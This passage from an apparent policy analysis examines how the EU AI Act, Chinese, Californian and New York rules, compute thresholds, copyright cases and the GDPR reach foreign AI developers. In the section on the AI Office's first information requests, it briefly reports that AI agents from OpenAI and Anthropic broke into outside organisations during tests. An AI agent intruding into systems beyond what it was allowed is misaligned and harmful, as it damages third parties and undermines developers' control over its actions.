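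The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The wording would therefore let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, although it would have trouble defending that as proportionate unless the breach was flagrant. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but expressly authorises only fines, so it is unclear whether a penalty could grow for each day that a provider refused a request. This uncertainty helps providers, because a developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU might lose more by withdrawing for a year than by paying the maximum fine once.

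### The first information requests

The Office started with the mildest of its powers, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for foreign providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

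The requests came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office asked both companies about these incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines.

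Staffing may limit the Office more than the wording of Article 93 does. Agence Europe put the Office's total staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, roughly one for each of the more than 30 companies that received a request in August. McNeil reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, though these figures may overlap. According to Christoph, the non-profit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but its staff still have to read the companies' answers and decide which companies to check.

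### China, California and New York

Other governments also attach duties to offering AI, but they don't all define offering the same way. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The measures therefore cover a foreign chatbot open to users in Shanghai, but not a Chinese laboratory that trains a model, uses it internally and sells it only abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

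This scope fits the measures' purpose. Many of their rules concern what a service may tell the public, and some providers have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A model that nobody in mainland China can use does not affect public opinion there. The same scope would work badly for a law on dangerous capabilities, because a model can do damage in a country where its developer has never offered it.

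California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires the makers of image, video and audio generators to provide a detection tool and to mark content. It covers systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users worldwide. South Korea, by contrast, counts only users in South Korea when it decides which foreign companies need a representative. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data when they make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, regardless of how many users it has.

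A small foreign developer could be covered by the text of the Californian laws and still persuade a court that California has no jurisdiction over it, because American courts generally look for activity aimed at the state.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Its definitions contain no geographical condition, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Because the law doesn't specify a link to California, the link has to come from general American law, which limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere and which companies its courts can summon. In practice the link is usually the developer's presence in the state, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta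 all have their headquarters there. SB 53 therefore works more like a rule for local companies than a rule for products on sale, and its reach would shrink if those companies moved.

New York has fewer such companies, and its legislators wrote the required connection to the state into the law. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. Deployment is the condition most foreign developers would meet.

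| Law | What connects a developer to the place |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Supplying the model on the Union market, directly or inside another firm's system |
| China's 2023 interim measures | Providing a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |
| California SB 942 | Public accessibility in California, plus one million monthly users anywhere |
| California AB 2013 | Making a system publicly available to Californians |
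| California SB 53 | No express link; in practice, the developer's presence in California |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York |

A developer that offers one model everywhere must meet all of these duties. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Chinese measures and SB 942. They warn that penalties can accumulate because a single AI decision may break several sets of rules.

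### Keeping a model out of a country

A company can avoid these laws by not offering its model in the country. That is their main weakness, and their force depends on developers wanting access to the market more than they dislike the rules. The EU can demand a lot because it has some 450 million residents. If a country of five million copied the AI Act's requirements, developers might not offer their models there.

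Companies more often delay a launch in a country than withhold a product permanently. Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and the United Kingdom. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU about a year and a half after the United States. Data protection law was the main obstacle in both cases. Regulators may use a delay to obtain changes, so it is not always a failure of regulation. Google added information and controls for users before Bard's EU launch, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions.

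Europe had more difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, but not because of EU rules. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the American government, after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to lobby for weeks for a place. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access on national-security grounds. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Anthropic then halted access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the preview, but ENISA lost it.

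Two weeks later, Anthropic received clearance to restore Mythos 5 access for certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA got access in September, three months after the first selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). An EU spokesman attributed this to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU thus negotiated for access rather than compelling it.

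Virkkunen had predicted that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers. But Article 92 applies to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the Union market. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe altogether, the Office may have no right to examine it. Laws that apply because a model is offered in the country may therefore not cover models that a developer considers too dangerous for general release.

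When a developer withholds a model from Europe, it gives up revenue there, at least for a time, but others often lose more. European businesses have to compete against foreign rivals with better tools, and consumers have to wait. If the model can find software vulnerabilities, the people who defend hospitals and power grids also lose time to fix them, and their systems run much of the same software as everyone else's.

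Whether residents gain anything from losing access to a model depends on the risk. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, keeping it out of Europe protects Europeans from that advice. But if a model helps people break into computer networks, keeping it out doesn't protect anyone, because a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a bank in Madrid. The EU also loses the model's defensive benefits, so regulators have a reason to offer restricted access to security agencies and researchers even when they want a general release to wait. The Commission has promised a plan for such structured access, according to The Next Web.

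### Open-weight models

Regulating AI by where it is offered assumes that a developer controls who gets its model and has something to lose in the country. Neither may be true of a developer that gives its weights away. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes this case against relying on the AI Act for open models from China. The Act does cover them, because uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. But the Act is hard to enforce against open models because, as CEPS points out, border controls do not stop a downloadable file, and an authorised representative has no control over copies of it.

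CEPS's main evidence is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, and Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, and run them without the app. The ban affected ordinary users, who want an app, but did little to stop companies and skilled individuals from using the model.

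Open models matter more because the best of them are not far behind the best closed ones. CEPS cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the top closed model led the top open one by only 3.3 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a blind coding leaderboard. Preference rankings are a fair guide to which models businesses will want to use, though a poor one to dangerous capabilities.

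CEPS proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute model weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. From January 2027, an amendment to California's SB 942 will prohibit platforms from knowingly offering Californians a generative AI system for download if it does not mark its content as the law requires. Platforms are easier to regulate than a developer in Hangzhou because they have offices, staff and paying customers in the West. But CEPS notes that copies also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks. A rule for platforms would therefore work best before a model's release or within hours of it, and would mainly affect businesses that prefer a reputable source.

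The United States has the same problem with its own companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen compare these models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove, and argue that models are harder to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

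Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One assistant based on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. According to the report, neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. The House chairmen openly want to reduce dependence on China and chose their examples to illustrate a danger, but the facts about the companies come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings. A deployment rule handles this situation badly because there is no sale to regulate and no foreign revenue to fine.

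Still, Airbnb is an American company. The committees obtained documents from it, and Congress could require it to disclose which models it uses, test them or replace them. The chairmen rely on the same authority over domestic firms when they recommend that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The EU has similar options. A European firm that builds a hiring tool on Alibaba's Qwen is the provider of that tool, and from December 2027 it will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems whether or not Alibaba cooperates with EU regulators. A rule for the domestic firm may be enough to address harms that come from how a business uses a model, such as an unfair ranking of job applicants.

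Rules for businesses that use a model are a weaker answer to harms that come from the model itself. Airbnb cannot document how Alibaba trained Qwen, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect how such models differ in behaviour and security. Rules for businesses also do nothing about people who intend to break the law. The committee cites break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Public reports attribute them to an attacker who used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

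## Laws that apply because a model is trained or hosted in the country

The country where a developer trains a model can set conditions before anyone, including a criminal, has the model's weights. Few countries have done this, and the best-known AI rules about computing power don't depend on where the computers are.

### Thresholds based on size

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations determines which models offered in the EU carry extra duties for systemic risk, regardless of where they were trained. If the American company in the hiring case trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in Texas and offered it in the EU, it would have these duties. If it trained the same model in a French data centre and sold it only in Singapore, it normally would not.

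The European Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC, compares two ways of measuring training computation, one based on the model's parameters and the other on hardware. The usual formula for the parameter-based approach is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need:

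C = 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

That is just above the EU's threshold. With 16 trillion tokens the result would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below it.

The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40 per cent of that, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An inspector could do this calculation from a data centre's records without knowing the model's design.

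California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. A developer would reach that figure by multiplying both the parameters and the tokens in the example by about 3.2. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in either state. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models would go from the EU threshold to the state threshold in about 20 months. Ansari also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

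The Commission can revise the EU's threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Although the threshold creates only a presumption, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects it to matter more than that suggests, because it gives an AI Office with limited resources a clear way to decide which models to examine.

### How a compute hook works

The American rule that came closest to applying because of where computing takes place was part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, even if nobody was using it to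 train a model. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that fast would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to deceive. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on their energy performance every year, but the purpose of that system is energy efficiency.

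Data centres are easier to find than software because they use so much electricity. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as a European household uses in a year. Infrared cameras can detect undeclared data centres by their heat. But power use alone can't show whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

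Cloud companies' records are more informative. For billing, the companies already track which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Researchers have used this kind of data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari cautions that nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. The records also don't cover companies that use their own chips.

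Governments can also require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. The 2023 order included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and act when the total reached set fractions of a regulatory threshold. They would not need to see the customer's data or code. With the chips in the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, so a warning at 10 per cent would come after 700,000.

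These checks give the host country a company within its borders that can stop the activity, which output and deployment rules often lack. In the hiring case, Texas or the federal government could order the data-centre operator to end a training run even if the developer refused to cooperate. However, a customer can weaken the checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total.

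Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before starting a large training run. The government could require it to protect the weights against theft and to stop for safety tests at agreed points, and data centres would have to refuse unlicensed runs. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a system. In the EU, according to Freshfields, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold. But a notice only gives the Commission information, and the duty to notify depends on the developer's plans for the EU market. Licensing would do more to prevent harm, but officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, and every month of delay would be expensive for the developer.

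A country could also regulate hosting by requiring developers to run their most powerful models only in approved domestic data centres, where inspectors could examine the machines and have them switched off in an emergency. The basic technology exists, since cloud companies already let customers choose the region where their software runs. Such a rule would not prevent people abroad from using the model over the internet, and it could not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

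Customers are also harder to check when a model is running than when it is being trained. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company running a long job, while a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy.

### The countries that could use it

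A law that applies because of where computing hardware is located is useful only to countries that have the hardware. The capacity estimates that Carpinelli and colleagues cite include data centres that do no AI work, so they are only a rough guide to where the largest training runs could take place. Even so, the concentration of capacity in the United States and China suggests that these two governments could regulate most frontier training through hardware on their own territory, while most others could regulate little or none of it.

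The United States could regulate AI outside its borders by setting rules for the data centres that American companies run abroad and by using its control over chip exports.

The EU has many customers but relatively few AI chips, which helps explain why it relies on access to its market. Because the chips are concentrated in the United States, the most important legal basis for regulating AI through computing hardware depends on American politics. The US federal government abandoned its reporting rule less than 15 months after creating it.

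### Doing more with less training

Compute rules assume that powerful models need a lot of training compute, but better algorithms reduce the amount needed. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis for its January 2025 reasoning model R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion as N, the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

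Thresholds can still be useful, because the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too. If they also use the most computation, they will usually be the first to build a model with a particular dangerous capability, and a threshold will cover them when they do. Regulators then have some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. How much time depends on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it halved every year, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ a little over three years later.

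Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers, can shorten that time. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, most generated with R1. Even if every example were 10,000 tokens long, training the largest of the six, which has 70 billion parameters, on all of them once would take about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

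The EU's counting rules deal with part of this problem. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as for the original training. The guidelines also have a specific rule for distilled and compressed versions of models trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge. However, a developer that uses an API to imitate a competitor's larger model may not know how much computation it took to train. The country that hosts the larger model may be better placed to respond, for example by requiring the model's provider to look for customers who collect answers in bulk.

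A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation to answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many attempts and choosing the best. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ when it does much more work on each answer. None of the EU, US and UK thresholds Ansari reviewed included this extra computation.

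Caputo made a similar argument in January 2025, when he expected the gains from larger pretraining runs to fade. Those gains have continued, but his objection doesn't depend on that forecast. Even while pretraining improves, a threshold will miss some powerful models if reasoning adds capability that the threshold doesn't count.

A company whose models reason at length for millions of users needs large data centres, so rules on hosting could cover the computation used to produce answers, which a training threshold misses. They would be less effective against someone who rented chips to work intensively on a single cyberattack. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that the commercial technology behind 15 of 20 possible controls on running models is already in use, but that none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

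For these reasons, Ansari regards training thresholds as a way to identify models that deserve attention, not as a complete system of regulation. That is a reasonable defence of the EU's threshold, but a weak defence of a licensing system that would exempt developers below the threshold from every safety condition.

### Spreading training out or moving it

Developers can divide training among several places. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens by computers in five countries. In May 2025 it released a 32-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on machines connected by contributors around the world. These were small projects. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations according to the 6ND formula, less than a hundredth of the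 EU's threshold.

Splitting a larger training run across sites could similarly avoid a rule applied to each site separately. If a developer divided a run of 10²⁵ operations equally among data centres in five countries, each would host only 2 × 10²⁴. Ansari notes that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers. A government could instead require the developer to report its total, but it would have to trust the developer or obtain records from the other four countries. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the totals developers reported.

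A developer could also leave the country to avoid its laws. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to countries with looser rules. Rättzén, an intellectual property lawyer, had not seen developers relocate for that reason when he wrote. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. The project shows that companies can build abroad, but money and electricity are more likely reasons for it than avoiding regulation.

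Companies can't move data centres the way they can move model weights. A new site needs land, chips and a connection to the power grid, and few existing sites are large enough for a frontier training run. A developer's threat to leave is therefore weaker for a run planned for next month than for one planned in three years. The threat is also weaker against the developer's home country, which can regulate its own companies wherever they train.

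### The place of training in copyright law

Copyright law is a clear example of regulation based on where a model is trained. Each country's law generally covers copying within its own territory, and developers copy vast numbers of protected works when they prepare data and train models. The same training can therefore infringe copyright in one country but not in another.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, filed in 2023, the picture agency Getty's main claim was that the London company Stability AI had used its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI replied that the processing and hosting had taken place outside the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty eventually accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim. Stability AI's presence in London did not help Getty,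 because the law depended on where the copying took place, not on the company's nationality.

The High Court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs in the UK would have been lawful. The judge, Joanna Smith, had this recorded in the court's order, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

Getty used its remaining copyright claim to try to hold Stability AI liable even though the model was trained abroad. UK law prohibits people from importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright, so importing the model was unlawful. If the court had agreed, foreign training could have created liability as soon as a company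 supplied the model in Britain.

In its judgment of 4 November 2025, the court accepted part of the argument. It recognised that an "article" could be intangible, so the rule was not limited to physical objects (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But the judge held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

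She allowed Getty to appeal on this point, saying it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty won, where a model is trained would matter much less in the UK.

One week after the High Court's judgment, a German court ruled against OpenAI without relying on the place of training. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics reproducibly contained in the models behind ChatGPT, versions 4 and 4o. The court treated this memorisation as copying and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

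The EU allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, under certain conditions. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court accepted that this exception covered preparing training data but not memorisation in the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

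OpenAI could comply with the part of the order about storage by keeping the models on servers outside Germany, but this would not address the court's finding that ChatGPT's answers to users also infringed. The case is not final because OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, found some of the court's reasoning helpful and some unconvincing.

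The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence. The British judge concluded that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs, while the German court found that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics. Image generators can also reproduce some of their training data. Rättzén cites a test of an early version of Stable Diffusion in which about 1.2 per cent of 100,000 randomly selected captions produced images that might be similar enough to count as copies.

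If a model contains a protected work, any country where the model is hosted or supplied can treat it as a copy of that work, and the place of training matters much less. If the model learned from the work without storing it, the rights holder has to rely mainly on the law of the country where the model was trained.

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach it, a Hungarian publisher objects to how Google's Gemini chatbot uses news articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court in November to concentrate on articles the chatbot retrieves from the web to answer questions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). In his view, EU law can regulate that use without departing from the territorial principle. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports his conclusion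 that the practice may infringe publishers' rights.

Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. He discusses training outside the EU anyway, but warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional. The court does not have to follow his opinion, and if it follows it, it can decide the case without ruling on training outside the EU.

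### Recital 106 and training abroad

The EU tries to deal with training abroad in its AI Act. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that providers should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" take place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. In the hiring case, the American company would have to respect European opt-outs when training in Texas if it later offered the model in the EU.

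Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, objects that this contradicts the territorial principle. In an example he takes from the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert, a company does all its data mining and training in Japan, where the rules are more permissive, and then offers the model in the EU. A European author sues because the company ignored an opt-out. Even if a European court could hear the case, it would have to apply Japanese copyright law to the training and would probably find no infringement. The later launch in Europe would not change this, because the copying had already happened in Japan.

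Quintais also objects to the use of a recital. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and if that law does not apply to training in Japan, there may be nothing for the policy to cover. The recital would then create a duty that the article does not contain, which a recital cannot do. He wrote the brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. Both companies would benefit if his view prevailed, though his legal argument doesn't depend on who paid for it.

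Other scholars defend the rule as a condition of entering the market. On their view, the EU refuses to let providers sell models in Europe unless they respected European opt-outs, much as it refuses unsafe products from foreign factories. It does not claim that the company broke copyright law in Japan. This answers the objection about territory well, since the duty depends on a sale inside the EU. The objection about wording is harder to answer this way, because legislators who wanted such a condition could have put it in Article 53.

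Quintais also discusses a compromise under which the duty would apply only if the provider had copied material from websites hosted on servers in the EU. That would create a territorial link, but courts would have to work out where the servers for millions of pages were when a program visited them. The same difficulty puts developers who train abroad at risk. Quintais warns that some copying during a long development process may be connected closely enough to the EU for its copyright law to apply.

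Rättzén reads Article 53 more broadly, as support for applying the opt-out rule abroad, but he doubts that the rule helps authors much. It covers only general-purpose models, so it would not reach a specialised system trained abroad on the same works. A provider might also have a detailed policy and fail to follow it. And if the duty exists only under the AI Act, any fine goes to public authorities and the author receives nothing.

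He also thought developers could avoid the rule by supplying a model only to businesses outside the EU, which would then sell finished systems in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since closed much of this gap by treating the original developer as the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU.

### Regulating outputs instead

Rättzén compares training with a patented manufacturing process. Companies could once avoid a process patent by making goods in a country where the patent did not apply and then importing them. Many countries changed their laws to let patent holders act against the imported goods too. He suggests giving copyright holders a similar right. A company that put a model on the domestic market would be liable if anyone, in any country, had used protected works without permission to develop it. Each country could decide which exceptions to allow.

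Patent law has an advantage over copyright because the Paris Convention, an international treaty on industrial property, expressly provides for rights over imported products made by a patented process. Copyright treaties have no equivalent. Countries also disagree much more about whether training should require permission than about whether people should respect valid patents. If many countries adopted conflicting rules on training, a developer would have to satisfy all of them in a single training run.

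Because of these difficulties, Rättzén asks whether countries should regulate what models produce and leave the regulation of training to the country where it takes place. Authors and artists mainly lose income when generated works compete with theirs. A single work contributes very little to a model trained on a billion works, so compensation for copying it during training might be negligible. A rule on outputs would apply where someone generates or uses the competing text or image. Courts could then hear the case under domestic law without finding out where the developer's servers were.

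The Munich ruling shows that this can work when a chatbot reproduces protected lyrics but, as Rättzén acknowledges, most generated works are not similar enough to any particular original to infringe copyright. An illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures in her style would usually have no claim under existing law, either for the pictures or for training that was lawful where it happened. To help her, legislators would have to create a new right, such as a right to payment from companies that sell generated images in the country.

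## What the GDPR shows about reaching foreign firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a record of enforcement abroad, which most AI laws are too new to have. Since May 2018, it has applied to many companies outside the EU that handle information about people in the EU, and regulators have used it against AI companies with no office in Europe.

### How Article 3 works

Article 3 sets out three main connections that bring a company under the GDPR. The first is an establishment in the EU. The GDPR applies to personal data a company handles in the context of that establishment's activities, even when the servers are elsewhere. In the Google Spain case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule in an earlier law to a search engine run from the United States, because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it.

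A company with no establishment in the EU comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there, whether or not they pay. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. Under Recital 23, there should be signs that the company meant to serve them, such as prices in a European currency or references to European customers.

Finally, the GDPR covers a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour, as long as the behaviour takes place in the EU. Recital 24 gives the example of tracking people on the internet to profile them.

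The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, illustrates the limits of these rules with the example of an American tourist. While in Europe, the tourist downloads a news app that its American publisher aims only at the US market. The GDPR doesn't cover the publisher, although a leak of the tourist's data could do as much harm in Paris as in Chicago. A pure effects test would cover that harm, and the effects clause in South Korea's AI law might too if the tourist were in Seoul. The monitoring rule is broader than the rule on goods and services, because a company can monitor people without wanting them as customers.

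The GDPR can also affect foreign firms through their clients. In the hiring case, the Berlin employer is established in the EU and must protect the applicants' data. If the Singapore firm handles that data on the employer's instructions, the employer must impose data protection duties on it by contract and follow the EU's rules on sending data abroad. The firm then has duties to its client even if no European regulator can fine it.

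Article 27 requires a company with no establishment in the EU to appoint a representative there if it serves or monitors people in the EU. The representative must be in a member state where some of those people are. Public bodies are exempt, as are companies whose use of data is occasional and low-risk and doesn't involve sensitive data on a large scale. The representative gives regulators and individuals someone to contact, but isn't necessarily liable for the company's breaches. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the High Court in London rejected an attempt to hold a representative liable for them.

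The duty to appoint a representative in the EU is also hard to enforce, because a company that ignores it is unlikely to pay a fine for doing so. In 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €525,000 for LocateFamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers and had no EU representative.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has tested the GDPR's reach more than any other firm. It copies pictures of faces from the internet, converts each face into numbers and stores the result in a searchable database. A police officer can upload a photograph of a suspect and receive pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb.

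In 2021, privacy groups complained about Clearview AI to regulators in five jurisdictions. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* reports that all five regulators found the company's conduct illegal. Austria's regulator did not impose a fine, but the other four did, and the Netherlands later fined the company too.

| Country | Year | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, according to noyb |
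| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid, according to noyb |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. Clearview did not challenge them in court, and there is no sign that any country has collected any of the money. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's explanation that the company has no EU establishment and has disregarded the decisions.

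The fines would matter to Clearview if regulators could collect them. Under a 2025 settlement of privacy claims in the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had used were to receive a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million. That values the whole company at roughly $225 million, and the EU fines come to nearly half of that. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a US appeals court has since set the settlement aside, partly because of its "meager" benefits. Even so, the US claimants had got Clearview to negotiate, which no EU regulator had managed.

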